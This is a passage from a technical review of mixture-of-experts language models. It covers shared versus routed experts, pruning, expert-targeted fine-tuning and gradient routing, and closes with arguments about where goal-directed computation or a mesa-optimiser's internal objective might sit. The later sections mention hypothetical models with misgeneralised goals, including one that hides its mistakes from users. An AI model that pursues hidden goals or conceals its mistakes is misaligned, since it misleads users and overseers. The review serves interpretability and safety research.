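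Results from the smallest models are also weak evidence about the design. MoE models with 10 or 20 million active parameters never beat dense ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to too little training data. From 50 million upwards, even poorly configured MoE models often beat dense ones, so those results are more informative.

### Scaling studies that favour sharing

Two studies from Chinese companies reach the opposite conclusion. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group. In one set of experiments, they replaced between 0 and 83.3% of the active routed experts with shared ones, keeping the number of active experts and the computation per token fixed. The loss followed a U-shaped curve, and models with no shared experts usually did worse than models with a few.

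The best share of active experts to make shared fell as the training budget grew. It was 16.7%, equivalent to two of 12 active experts, up to about $10^{20}$ floating-point operations, and 8.3%, or one of 12, above that. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend a single shared expert for large models. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their budgets stopped at $3 \times 10^{20}$ and it is unclear whether the best share levels off at one expert or keeps falling towards zero.

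"Towards Greater Leverage" describes shared experts as having less effect than sparsity, the fraction of experts that run. Its large demonstration model, Ling-mini-beta, has one shared expert and uses 12 of 384 routed experts for each token. It matched a dense model with seven times as many active parameters, but the team did not train a version without the shared expert, so this result isn't evidence that sharing helps.

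Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tencent, make the strongest claim in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*. They ran 446 experiments and found that models with shared experts "significantly outperform" those without, and they call the shared expert essential. They also fitted a formula for the loss, which can be used to calculate the size of the benefit.

Let $S$ be the share of active experts that are shared, $N$ the total number of parameters and $N_a$ the active number. Rearranging their formula, and leaving out one term too small to matter, gives the extra loss from choosing a share other than the best one:

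$$\Delta L \approx m\,(S - S^*)^2\,\big(N^{-\alpha} + h\,N_a/N\big),$$

with $S^* \approx 0.315$, $m = 5.14$, $\alpha = 0.238$ and $h = 0.045$. For a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, the bracket comes to about 0.0077. Having no shared expert ($S=0$) then costs

$$5.14 \times 0.315^2 \times 0.0077 \approx 0.004.$$

This effect is tiny, and smaller than the formula's average error of 0.0059 in predicting the loss. It could still be real, because two matched runs can reveal a difference much smaller than the error in predicting either one. For a model the size of those trained in the study, with 2.4 billion parameters and 476 million active, the formula predicts that leaving out the shared expert raises the loss by 0.0075. It also predicts that a model trained on 50 billion tokens could make up for this with about 6% more data. A developer might well want to save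 that data, but it is hard to call the shared expert essential if so little extra text can make up for its absence.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the effect of the shared share becomes more pronounced as models grow, but in their formula it shrinks. The penalty for having no shared expert falls to about 0.002 for a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Their experiments extended only to 9 billion parameters, so they do not show which is right.

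### Why the studies disagree

Model size does not easily explain the disagreement. At about 20 training tokens per active parameter, the largest models of Li and colleagues used roughly $10^{19}$ operations, and those of Tian and colleagues used up to 30 times more. But Tian and colleagues found that smaller budgets favour more sharing, so if scale were the explanation, the smaller models should have benefited most from sharing.

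The results also don't fit the statistical argument for pooling, which implies that a common function helps most when data is scarce. Tian and colleagues trained each model on over three times the number of tokens that their own formulas gave as optimal, and DeepSeek's 2-billion-parameter model received about 330 tokens per active parameter. The models trained on only 20 tokens per parameter should therefore have gained the most from a shared expert, but they gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues varied the training data from 10 to 50 billion tokens and found that neither the best share nor the size of its effect depended on the amount of data.

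Li and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that earlier studies did not vary expert size and expert number separately. When Tian and colleagues made experts smaller, they also used more of them. They found the best results with experts about 1/24 the size of a standard feed-forward network, whereas Li and colleagues preferred experts between an eighth and a half of that size for most of their models.

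This could explain why they disagree about expert size, but it explains less about sharing, since Tian and colleagues kept expert size fixed when they varied the proportion of shared experts. Sharing might help only with certain expert sizes, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment that changes one factor at a time could miss this. Li and colleagues also suspect that Zhao and colleagues fitted their formula too closely to one range of models. It has 12 constants, which Zhao and colleagues fitted to 268 of their runs.

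The results may depend on which design each team started from. Tian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on models with a shared expert, then used the same settings for models without one. They checked that the settings carried over to different levels of sparsity, but this does not show that the settings suit both kinds of model equally well. Zhao and colleagues' standard models also had one shared expert. Li and colleagues, who found no benefit from a shared expert, based their models loosely on OLMoE, which doesn't have one.

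In a smaller study, *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small models in the style of DeepSeek's and OLMoE's designs. They report that shared experts helped in the DeepSeek style but not in the OLMoE style, as the original developers had found. The evidence is weak, because average accuracy varied by only about one percentage point within each style and was around 40% on tests where guessing would score about 33%. The DeepSeek-style versions with a shared expert also had one expert fewer in total, so the shared expert was not the only difference.

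Still, an effect of a few thousandths in the loss could easily change sign with the learning rate or some other detail. A better experiment would tune the settings separately for models with and without a shared expert, at several expert sizes. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the effect is small and its direction depends on the rest of the design.

### What developers have chosen

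Zhao and colleagues list the designs of nine open-weight models available in September 2025. The last column below uses their formula to estimate how much each model loses by not having the best share of shared experts. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts picked | Active / total parameters | Estimated extra loss |
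|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 4 | 3.6 / 21 billion | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 8 | 3 / 30 billion | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0 | 8 | 22 / 235 billion | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 4 | 5.1 / 117 billion | 0.002 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 1 | 8 | 13 / 80 billion | 0.002 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 8 | 12 / 106 billion | 0.002 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1 | 8 | 32 / 355 billion | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 37 / 671 billion | 0.001 |
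| Kimi-K2 | 1 | 8 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.001 |

Zhao and colleagues cite these designs in support of their advice to use one or two shared experts. But four of the nine have no shared experts, and the share in the other five is 11%, below the 13–31% they recommend. Those five also all use the same number of shared experts and the same number of selected experts, perhaps because developers copied a design that worked rather than each testing it themselves.

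Alibaba has used both designs, with a shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE and none in Qwen3. Capable models of both kinds exist, so a shared expert is not necessary for general ability. The table can't show which design is better, because the models also differ in their data, size and training.

### Hardware and stability

A developer may want a shared expert even if it does not lower the loss. If every processor keeps a copy, a shared expert avoids the communication between processors that an extra routed expert can cause. Rajbhandari and colleagues originally used a shared expert for this reason.

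Shared experts can also help when a routed expert receives too many tokens. Some systems limit how many tokens each routed expert can process and drop the excess, which goes straight to the next layer. In a model with a shared expert, the dropped tokens would still get some feed-forward processing. Systems that never drop tokens don't gain this advantage, and Li and colleagues found that such systems usually perform better. The advantage also can't explain the improvement in DeepSeek's small models, because they dropped no tokens.

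Qiu and colleagues conclude that shared experts make training more stable but reduce specialisation. The second conclusion seems to contradict the designers' view that sharing frees routed experts to specialise. However, Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation by how much accuracy falls when the router picks experts at random. In a model with a shared expert, random routing leaves that expert in place and changes fewer of the experts that run. Accuracy should therefore fall less even if the routed experts are just as specialised.

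The shared expert does not need to do general work to provide any of these practical benefits. Developers could keep it for speed or stability regardless of what it computes, so its popularity is weak evidence about its function.

### What equal loss can show

Models with and without a shared expert reach nearly equal loss, which is evidence against the strongest version of the redundancy argument. If all text needed a function large enough to fill an expert, and every routed expert had to keep its own copy, a model without a shared expert should be much worse. So either the common function is much smaller than an expert, or it is not copied into every routed expert.

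Attention or a few heavily used routed experts could do the general computation instead of a shared expert. The computation could also be split across several experts that the router often picks together. The loss might be almost the same in each case, even though the general computation happens in quite different parts of the model.

Other results from Tian and colleagues suggest that a model's always-active computation can happen in different places. Attention's share of the computation could range from 20% to 50% with little effect on performance. Replacing the first one to three layers of experts in a 60-layer model with dense layers also made little difference. These experiments did not track any particular function, but they make it plausible that general computation can move from one part of a model to another without much loss of performance.

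A shared expert is harder to do without when the rest of the model cannot adapt. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports training a small set of experts to imitate one feed-forward layer of Pythia-70m, an already trained dense model. Each version used 256 hidden units per token. The imitation missed 2.97% of the variation in the layer's output when all the units were in routed experts, and 2.28%, about a quarter less, when half were in a shared expert.

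This suggests that the original layer did something on most tokens that an always-active network could reproduce more efficiently. The imitation had to reproduce that one layer's output, so attention and other layers could not take over any of the computation. They can when a model is trained from scratch, which may be why such a model gains so little from a shared expert. But the experiment involved one layer of a very small model, and what the layer did on most tokens could be as simple as adding the same vector to every token.

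Average loss can also hide differences in functions that a model rarely uses. If a shared expert improved a function needed on one token in a thousand, reducing the loss on those tokens by one point, the average would fall by only 0.001, less than most of the differences in these studies. Planning the next step of a long task could be such a function, since a model might do it at only a few points in a text. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ in how well they plan and in which components do the planning.

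## Whether narrow skills can be removed, retrained or confined to chosen experts

Two models with equal loss may store the same skill in different places, so researchers have to change particular experts to find out where it is. If routed experts hold narrow skills, deleting or retraining a few of them should change one skill and leave the rest unchanged. If deleting them harmed every skill, that would suggest they were general, and if it harmed none, that the model has substitutes for them.

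### Deleting one domain's experts

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer, on mathematics, programming and science problems, and ranked the routed experts in every layer by the total gate value each received in each domain. The top 16 experts differed almost completely between domains. The researchers then removed the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain but for neither of the other two.

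| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Each removal lowered the score in its own domain by 7.6 to 11.8 points and changed the other two scores by at most 2.3. The removals serve as controls for one another, since deleting the programming experts did not lower the mathematics score. This is good evidence that some routed experts in a large model matter much more for one broad subject than for others.

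However, the deletion did not fully remove either skill. R1 still solved two thirds of the AIME problems without its mathematics experts. Without its science experts, it kept about three quarters of its lead over random guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. The rest of each skill must depend on experts that several domains use, on the shared expert, or on attention. The label "mathematics only" is also relative to these three domains, and the same experts might matter for finance or engineering.

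### Keeping only one domain's experts

Dong and colleagues also tried the reverse, which was to keep half of the routed experts and choose that half for a single domain. Their method, EASY-EP, needs 25 example problems with the model's own answers. It gives expert $i$ the score

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\|\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t)\|\,\big(1 - \cos(u_t, \tilde u_t)\big),$$

where $\tilde u_t$ is the token's vector after the routed experts have added their outputs. An expert scores highly if it writes strongly on tokens whose vectors the routed experts turn in a new direction. The table shows how R1 did with 128 of its 256 routed experts. AgentBench-OS tests tasks on a computer's operating system, USMLE is a medical licensing exam and FinanceIQ tests financial knowledge.

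| Half chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | AgentBench-OS | USMLE | FinanceIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (all experts kept) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| All domains together | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 | 58.0 |
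| Nothing (random half) | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 |

The model keeps nearly all of its performance in the target domain but loses a lot in the others. On the medical exam, the half of the experts chosen for mathematics even scored lower than a random half, although another random half might score differently. Choosing experts for mathematics apparently discards some that are needed for medical questions.

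But a single half of the experts, chosen for all the domains together, also did well on everything except finance. Mathematics did almost as well when it shared that half with five other domains, so it cannot need all 128 of the experts chosen for it alone. The results are consistent with each domain relying on a fairly small set of its own experts plus some that many domains use.

The form of the text used to choose experts matters as much as its subject. When Dong and colleagues used ordinary mathematical text from pre-training data to choose which half of the experts to keep, R1 scored 29.3 on AIME instead of 79.2. With general web pages, it scored zero on both AIME and LiveCodeBench. The "mathematics experts" are therefore mainly the experts that run while R1 generates a solution, which differ from those that run when it processes text about mathematics.

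The same pattern appears in a harsher test that kept only 64 experts, chosen for medicine. R1 fell from 92.7 to 26.6 on the medical exam, while DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture but does not write long chains of reasoning, fell only from 87.5 to 84.6. Dong and colleagues suspect that the pruned R1 kept its knowledge but could no longer sustain long answers, which would mean that pruning can destroy a general ability before a narrow one.

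### Why surviving performance can mislead

Pruning methods that do not target one domain can remove just as many experts. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) score each expert by the length of its output vector times its gate value, averaged over the tokens it processes. This protects experts that run rarely but contribute strongly when they do. The researchers removed half of the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2. Average programming scores fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 61.9% and from 63.1% to 62.4% respectively. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell more, from 75.0% to 69.2% and from 78.0% to 64.3%. When they removed the least-used half instead, programming scores dropped to 1.0% and 5.6%.

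It is tempting to conclude that the deleted experts held knowledge unrelated to programming. However, when the router can no longer pick expert $j$, it promotes the next-ranked expert $i$ in its place. Leaving out the effect of rescaling the other gates, the layer's output changes by

$$g_j\,\mathrm{FFN}_j(u) - g'_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u),$$

where $g'_i$ is the new expert's gate value. This difference can be small for several reasons. The router may never have picked expert $j$ on programming text, in which case the expert may well belong to another domain. But expert $j$ may also have run often and contributed little, or expert $i$ may write nearly the same vector. In those cases the deleted expert was redundant, and its removal tells us nothing about specialisation.

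Substitution is probably common. According to *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), a pruned model usually still uses some of the experts it would have picked and replaces the others. To separate the explanations, researchers could check how often the deleted experts ran on the test problems before pruning. If they ran often and the score held up after pruning, the model had substitutes for them.

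REAP's results also depend on the text that researchers use to score the experts. For the two largest models, this text included programming exercises, calls to software tools and records of programming agents at work, which may explain why programming ability was best preserved. When Lasby and colleagues used only general web text, programming accuracy fell sharply, in some models to zero. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they pruned neurons instead of experts. Researchers therefore learn little from a single score after pruning unless they also vary the text and test other domains, as Dong and colleagues did.

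### Retraining chosen experts

Developers often want to add a skill to a trained model without damaging the skills it has. In 2024, DeepSeek tried to do this by training only a few routed experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, call the method expert-specialised fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. They ran 32 samples of the new task, each 4,096 tokens long, through DeepSeek-V2-Lite.
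2. They scored each routed expert by its average gate value, or alternatively by its share of the router's picks.
3. In each layer, they selected the highest-scoring experts until the scores added up to 0.1 for gate values or 0.2 for picks.
4. They trained only these experts, between 5% and 15% of the total, and froze everything else.

The researchers tested mathematics, programming and four unfamiliar tasks, such as translating Cherokee and turning spoken-style commands into structured data. Training only the experts selected by gate value raised the average score from 33.6 to 50.2, close to the 51.0 reached by training the whole model. LoRA, a common alternative that adds small trainable matrices throughout the model, reached 44.9. General ability also fell less than with LoRA. The average over seven general benchmarks dropped from 62.4 to 61.5 when the researchers trained the experts the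 router picked most often, and to 59.1 with LoRA.

This shows that training a few routed experts is enough to learn a new task, but not that those experts already had the skill. In the version based on picks, the selected experts receive little more than a fifth of the router's picks on the task. The rest go to routed experts that training never changes, and the shared experts and attention also run unchanged. The selected experts may just learn to correct what the rest of the model produces.

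Training fewer parameters could also explain much of the reduced forgetting. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate for their method that was a third of the rate for full training and a tenth of the rate for LoRA, which made its updates smaller as well. They do report that their ablations support selecting experts by relevance. A successor, *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), describes a method for finding and training the experts that help a model answer from a supplied text instead of from memory. The method first trains only the router on this skill, to find which experts it comes to select most, and then trains those experts. The model forgot less than after full training, but the paper describes forgetting as proportional to the number of trained parameters. If so, training a random set of experts of the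 same size might cause just as little forgetting.

Wang and colleagues compared shared and routed parameters and concluded that developers should prioritise training the routed ones. This fits the view that changing a shared expert affects every task, although changing attention would too.

Freezing the experts does not fully protect old skills either, because a skill can depend on the router as well as on the experts it selects. *SAME* (2026) studied a model that learns a series of tasks with images and text. The researchers kept the experts and internal vectors from the first task fixed and let only the router change. Accuracy on that task fell by up to 2.1% because the router no longer sent tokens to exactly the same experts.

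### A check on the standing committee

Wang and colleagues' preparatory measurements are also relevant to whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a general core of routed experts. The committee study found that two subjects typically share five or six of their top six experts in this model, but it recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged routing over every token in their samples and found that two samples of the same task shared nearly all of their top six experts in a layer, while two different tasks shared almost none.

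The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cherokee translation and Python programming differ in language and format as well as in subject. The researchers had also given the model some further training before measuring it. But if a core of experts handled most of the routed computation on all text, those experts should appear in the top six for every task. The absence of such a core supports the explanation that the committees mostly reflect what the model does at the last token, when it is about to answer.

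### How gradient routing restricts learning

The studies so far look for a division that ordinary training has produced by itself. Developers can instead decide which parameters may learn from which data. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method for this, called gradient routing. The gradient is the signal that tells training how to adjust each parameter, and gradient routing blocks parts of it:

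1. Developers label some of the training data, for example as virology.
2. They choose the parameters that may learn from data with that label.
3. The model processes the text as usual, and training calculates the loss.
4. Before updating the model, training multiplies each parameter's gradient by a mask, which is 0 if the parameter may not learn from that text.
5. Afterwards, developers can delete the chosen parameters and test whether the skill has gone.

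In its simplest form, with learning rate $\eta$, the update for parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \sum_t m_i(d_t)\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $d_t$ is its label and $m_i$ is the mask. Unlike a mixture-of-experts router, which decides which experts compute, this mask decides only which parameters change.

The method can fail if the mask covers only the routed experts, because attention and the shared expert still learn from every virology text. Labels can also miss relevant text, and a model could infer some virology from unlabelled texts on ordinary biology.

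*Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025) applies a similar mask to experts during fine-tuning. It first counts how often the router picks each expert on each domain. After that, only the experts that a domain uses heavily receive gradients from its text. If two domains rely on the same expert, the method copies it so that each can train its own version. This brings back some of the duplication that DeepSeek introduced shared experts to avoid, because two domains can't use one copy and stay separate. The method still keeps a pool of experts for knowledge that all domains need.

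### Freezing the shared layers

FlexOlmo, a model design that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, takes separation further by training a separate expert on each domain of the data, then merging the experts into one model. The parameters that the experts have in common stay frozen while each expert trains, so a domain's text cannot change attention or any other common layer. Deleting an expert therefore removes everything the model learned from that domain's text during this stage, but not what the common layers had learned earlier.

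*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers while training an expert works for pre-training but not for post-training. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on tool use when the shared layers stayed frozen, close to its score before training, and 46.4 when those layers could change too. The researchers attribute part of the failure to new tokens in the tool-use data, which frozen embeddings could not learn to represent. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, needs changes to attention in particular.

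This is the most direct evidence here of a skill spreading into always-active parts. More than half of the tool-use expert's final score depended on changes outside the expert. After training, the researchers average the changed layers from all the experts, so the merged model keeps part of each skill in layers that run on every token. Deleting the tool-use expert would probably leave that part in place. Tool use is closer to goal-directed behaviour than knowledge of law or medicine, so its dependence on attention is a reason not to look for such behaviour only in experts.

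### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Monet tries to separate skills by making experts very small. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts, which would normally take far too much memory. They avoided this by building experts from interchangeable halves. In one of their two designs, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. With 512 choices for the first half and 512 for the second, a layer has $512^2 = 262{,}144$ combinations. The largest Monet model has 4.1 billion parameters. Models of this kind scored slightly below dense ones of similar size, with averages of 47.8% and 48.4% in one comparison at around 1.3 billion parameters.

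The researchers assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if the router gave it at least twice as much weight there as in any other subject. They then switched off each subject's experts, about 2.2% of all experts on average, and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy in the target subject fell by an average of 2.7 points, with drops ranging from 0.4 points in the mixed category "other" to 5.5 in chemistry. Accuracy in the remaining subjects fell by about 0.2 points.

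OLMoE is a useful comparison because its training did nothing to encourage experts to separate by subject. None of its experts met the same twofold criterion, so Park and colleagues instead removed the experts that were most often the top choice in each subject. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points in the target subject and 2.2 points in the others. Removing OLMoE's experts did more damage to the target subject, but the damage was much less confined to it.

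Monet's separation is impressive, but the amount removed is small. Models in its 1.3-billion-parameter class score only about 34–35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 2.7 points removes between a quarter and a third of their margin over guessing. The deletions had larger effects on a version trained on code. Switching off the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, while the other five languages lost about 1.1 points on average. Toxic language was harder to remove. Switching off 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77% without reducing general performance. Switching off 14.4% lowered it to 56%, and general performance fell by about one point.

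Some knowledge may remain because Monet's experts are not independent. Expert $(i,j)$ shares its first half with 511 other experts and its second half with another 511. Switching off one expert therefore does not delete its parameters, and other experts that share them may still supply some of the same knowledge. The attention layers, which were trained on all of the text, may also retain some. To measure how much remains, researchers could briefly retrain the reduced model on the missing subject and compare its learning speed with that of a model that had never seen the subject. If the reduced model learned much faster, the deletion had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

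### Letting documents choose their experts

Monet still leaves the router free to send neighbouring words to unrelated experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed this without labelling any subjects. Their idea is that words in one document usually concern the same subject, so they should use the same group of experts. For a document of $T$ tokens, training averages the router's scores $p_t$ and keeps the best $d$ experts as a pool:

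$$\mathcal{D} = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,\; d\Big).$$

The router then selects each token's experts only from this pool. Training varies the pool size $d$ at random from document to document, because a model trained with one size worked poorly with others. Training also balances the load across experts over many documents at once, since balancing within small batches would conflict with restricting each document to its pool.

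EMO and a standard model were each trained on a trillion tokens, with one shared expert and 127 routed experts per layer. Each model was then tested on a given subject with only the experts that matter most for that subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model lost over 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. The standard model still declined steeply when its experts were selected with the EASY-EP method.

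The standard model has a shared expert, so on the designers' view its routed experts should have specialised. The researchers grouped tokens by how the router scored the experts for them. In the standard model, the groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", which are grammatical categories that occur in all text. In EMO, which restricts each document to a pool of experts, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, politics and film reviews. A shared expert was therefore not enough to make the routed experts divide text by subject, whereas restricting each document to a pool did produce that division.

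*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the training method matters so much. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store each of several kinds of fact in a separate expert. Even in this ideal model, attention does general work for every task by separating the sentence pattern from its subject. The router then uses the pattern to pick an expert, and the expert looks up the answer. The proof shows only that such a model exists. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, training that explicitly rewarded task-specific routing matched tasks to experts much more clearly than standard training did.

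EMO's separation does not seem to reduce overall performance much. With all its experts, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU, against 42.4 for the standard model, but it was slightly worse on the other four sets of tests. Developers can also add much of the division late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min took a model that had been trained in the standard way on a trillion tokens and trained it with document pools for another 50 billion. When cut to a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, more than EMO's 1.4 but far less than the standard model lost.

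Restricting each document to a pool of experts seems to produce usable groups of experts with or without a shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min report that adding a shared expert improves performance, but their figures are mixed. They compared two models trained on less text, both with a fixed pool of 32 experts for each document. On MMLU, the model with a shared expert scored higher when all experts were available (33.6 against 31.9), but 0.4 to 0.9 points lower with each of the four smaller sets of experts. After fine-tuning, the two models were within half a point of each other at every size.

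The researchers suggest that developers could use such groups to withhold risky biomedical knowledge. That would mean discarding the biomedical experts and keeping the rest, but their main tests keep the experts for one subject and discard the others. EMO could do well on those tests and still fail to withhold biomedical knowledge, because the pool restricts only the routed experts. Its attention layers and shared expert learned from every biomedical document.

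## Where goal-directed computation would sit: the arguments

Researchers can look for the experts that process biomedical text because it has a recognisable vocabulary. They can't look for a goal in the same way, because a model that aims to please its user could pursue that aim in a legal memo, a proof or a computer program, and could also write all three without pursuing any goal.

### What makes computation goal-directed

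Goal-directed computation represents possible outcomes, ranks them and selects outputs accordingly. A policy is the rule by which a system turns inputs into actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly defines a policy as planning towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

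The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for the current state, the effects of actions and the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan using the rewards it predicts. The reward model is the first place to look for PlaNet's goal. A language model has no built-in equivalent, though it might still learn to represent outcomes and plans somewhere in its weights. The paper calls it an open question how far existing networks do this.

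*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known term for such a model, *mesa-optimiser*. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameter values. If it produces a model that runs its own search, that model is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective may differ from the one developers trained it on. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red could learn to seek either doors or red things. Nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it met a blue door.

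The term "mesa-optimiser" applies to the whole network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a smaller agent inside the network, so asking which expert is the mesa-optimiser would be a mistake. We can still ask which components carry out which part of the search, although *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that even this project has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

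The search and the goal could also be in different parts of the model. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding a model's internal search process and redirecting it towards a new goal. A commenter on the post describes a system in which one part chooses subgoals and a separate subroutine works out how to reach them. If a language model worked like this, shared experts could do the searching while another component determined what to search for.

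None of these writers discusses mixture-of-experts models. The three arguments below apply their ideas to the architecture, and are inferences rather than published positions.

### The case for the shared pathway

Shared experts are a likely place for goal-directed computation. A model that pursues a goal in many contexts must use the computation for that goal in all of them, and training tends to put widely needed computation in the parts that always run, which include the shared experts.

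johnswentworth (2022) makes the closest published argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He describes a process that takes almost any problem and returns a plan. The process can call itself on smaller problems, as when someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for a route to San Francisco. He expects training to favour one reusable search process over many separate ones, because a single process would solve varied problems with fewer parameters.

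Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model that makes this more precise. Suppose a system meets $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total amount $P$ of "optimisation power", measured by how many times it can halve the set of remaining options. It can spend this power on tuning responses to each situation, or on building a search process that contributes $x$ in every situation and costs $f(x)$ to build. Each situation then gets

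$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If each further unit of $x$ adds more to $f(x)$ than the one before, and $P$ is large enough, the best amount of search is the $x$ at which $f'(x) = N$. More varied environments therefore favour more search.

The model extends to experts. If $G$ groups of experts each had to build their own copy of the search process, building the copies would take $G f(x)$, and the best $x$ would satisfy $f'(x) = N/G$. With $f(x) = x^2$, for example, one common search process should contribute $N/2, but eight separate ones only $N/16$ each. This is the redundancy argument with search as the common function. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, so it indicates at most the direction of the effect.

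### Does a goal need to run everywhere?

The case for the shared pathway assumes that a goal operates in many contexts. Shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, suggests otherwise. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it as the view that values are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, a person who has enjoyed a friend's smile becomes more likely to repeat what led to it, but mainly in similar situations. If models acquire goals in the same way, a model could have a goal that operates only in programming tasks.

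*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that at least some goals will become broad. It cites InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. The model had probably learned something about instructions in general, since a separate learned rule for each language would not explain the French result.

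But a goal can apply in every subject and still need little computation. A model that hid its mistakes from users could do so in law, chemistry and programming, but the goal would affect only the tokens where there was a mistake to hide. Either an always-active component or a routed expert selected for those tokens could handle them.

### Does widely used computation settle in always-active parts?

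Several results from trained models count against this assumption. OLMoE has no shared experts, but it developed a stable core of neurons that mattered for factual recall. Five of the ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1 are routed. Models also reach nearly the same loss with and without a shared expert.

The theoretical argument from compactness is also uncertain. johnswentworth reasons that a compact solution leaves more parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. In a comment, Ivan Vendrov objects that it should then be possible to shrink large models to a tenth or a hundredth of their size without much damage, but in practice halving it is about the limit. He thinks training favours small parameter values because developers use weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. He adds that small values are not the same as a short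 description.

For experts, however, the two preferences agree. Weight decay in effect penalises the sum of squared parameters. If a function needs a weight matrix $W$, storing it in 64 routed experts adds $64\,\|W\|^2$ to that sum, compared with $\|W\|^2$ for storing it once. So Vendrov's objection barely weakens the expectation that training avoids copies. The single copy could still be in a shared expert, attention or one heavily used routed expert.

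### Why shared experts in particular?

Attention is also always active, and in DeepSeekMoE 16B it is about as large as the shared experts, so an argument based only on constant activity supports placing goal-directed computation in attention just as well. When developers trained experts separately for FlexOlmo, reinforcement learning in particular needed changes to attention, which also points towards attention.

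Qwen3 and gpt-oss have no shared experts. If those models pursue goals, the goal-directed computation must happen in other components, and a model with shared experts could use the same kinds of components.

The case for the shared pathway therefore shows only that, if a model has a broad goal that affects most of what it writes, some of the relevant computation probably takes place in parts that run on every token. It gives no reason to single out the shared experts among those parts.

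### The case for routed experts

Goal-directed behaviour may not come from one search process. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks mostly use heuristics, rules of thumb that imitate parts of a search. According to the post, GPT-3 probably plays chess by applying such rules rather than by calling an internal optimiser. A model with thousands of heuristics for different situations would need a lot of storage and a way to retrieve the right ones. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, routed experts hold about 91% of the parameters, and the router selects among them according to context.

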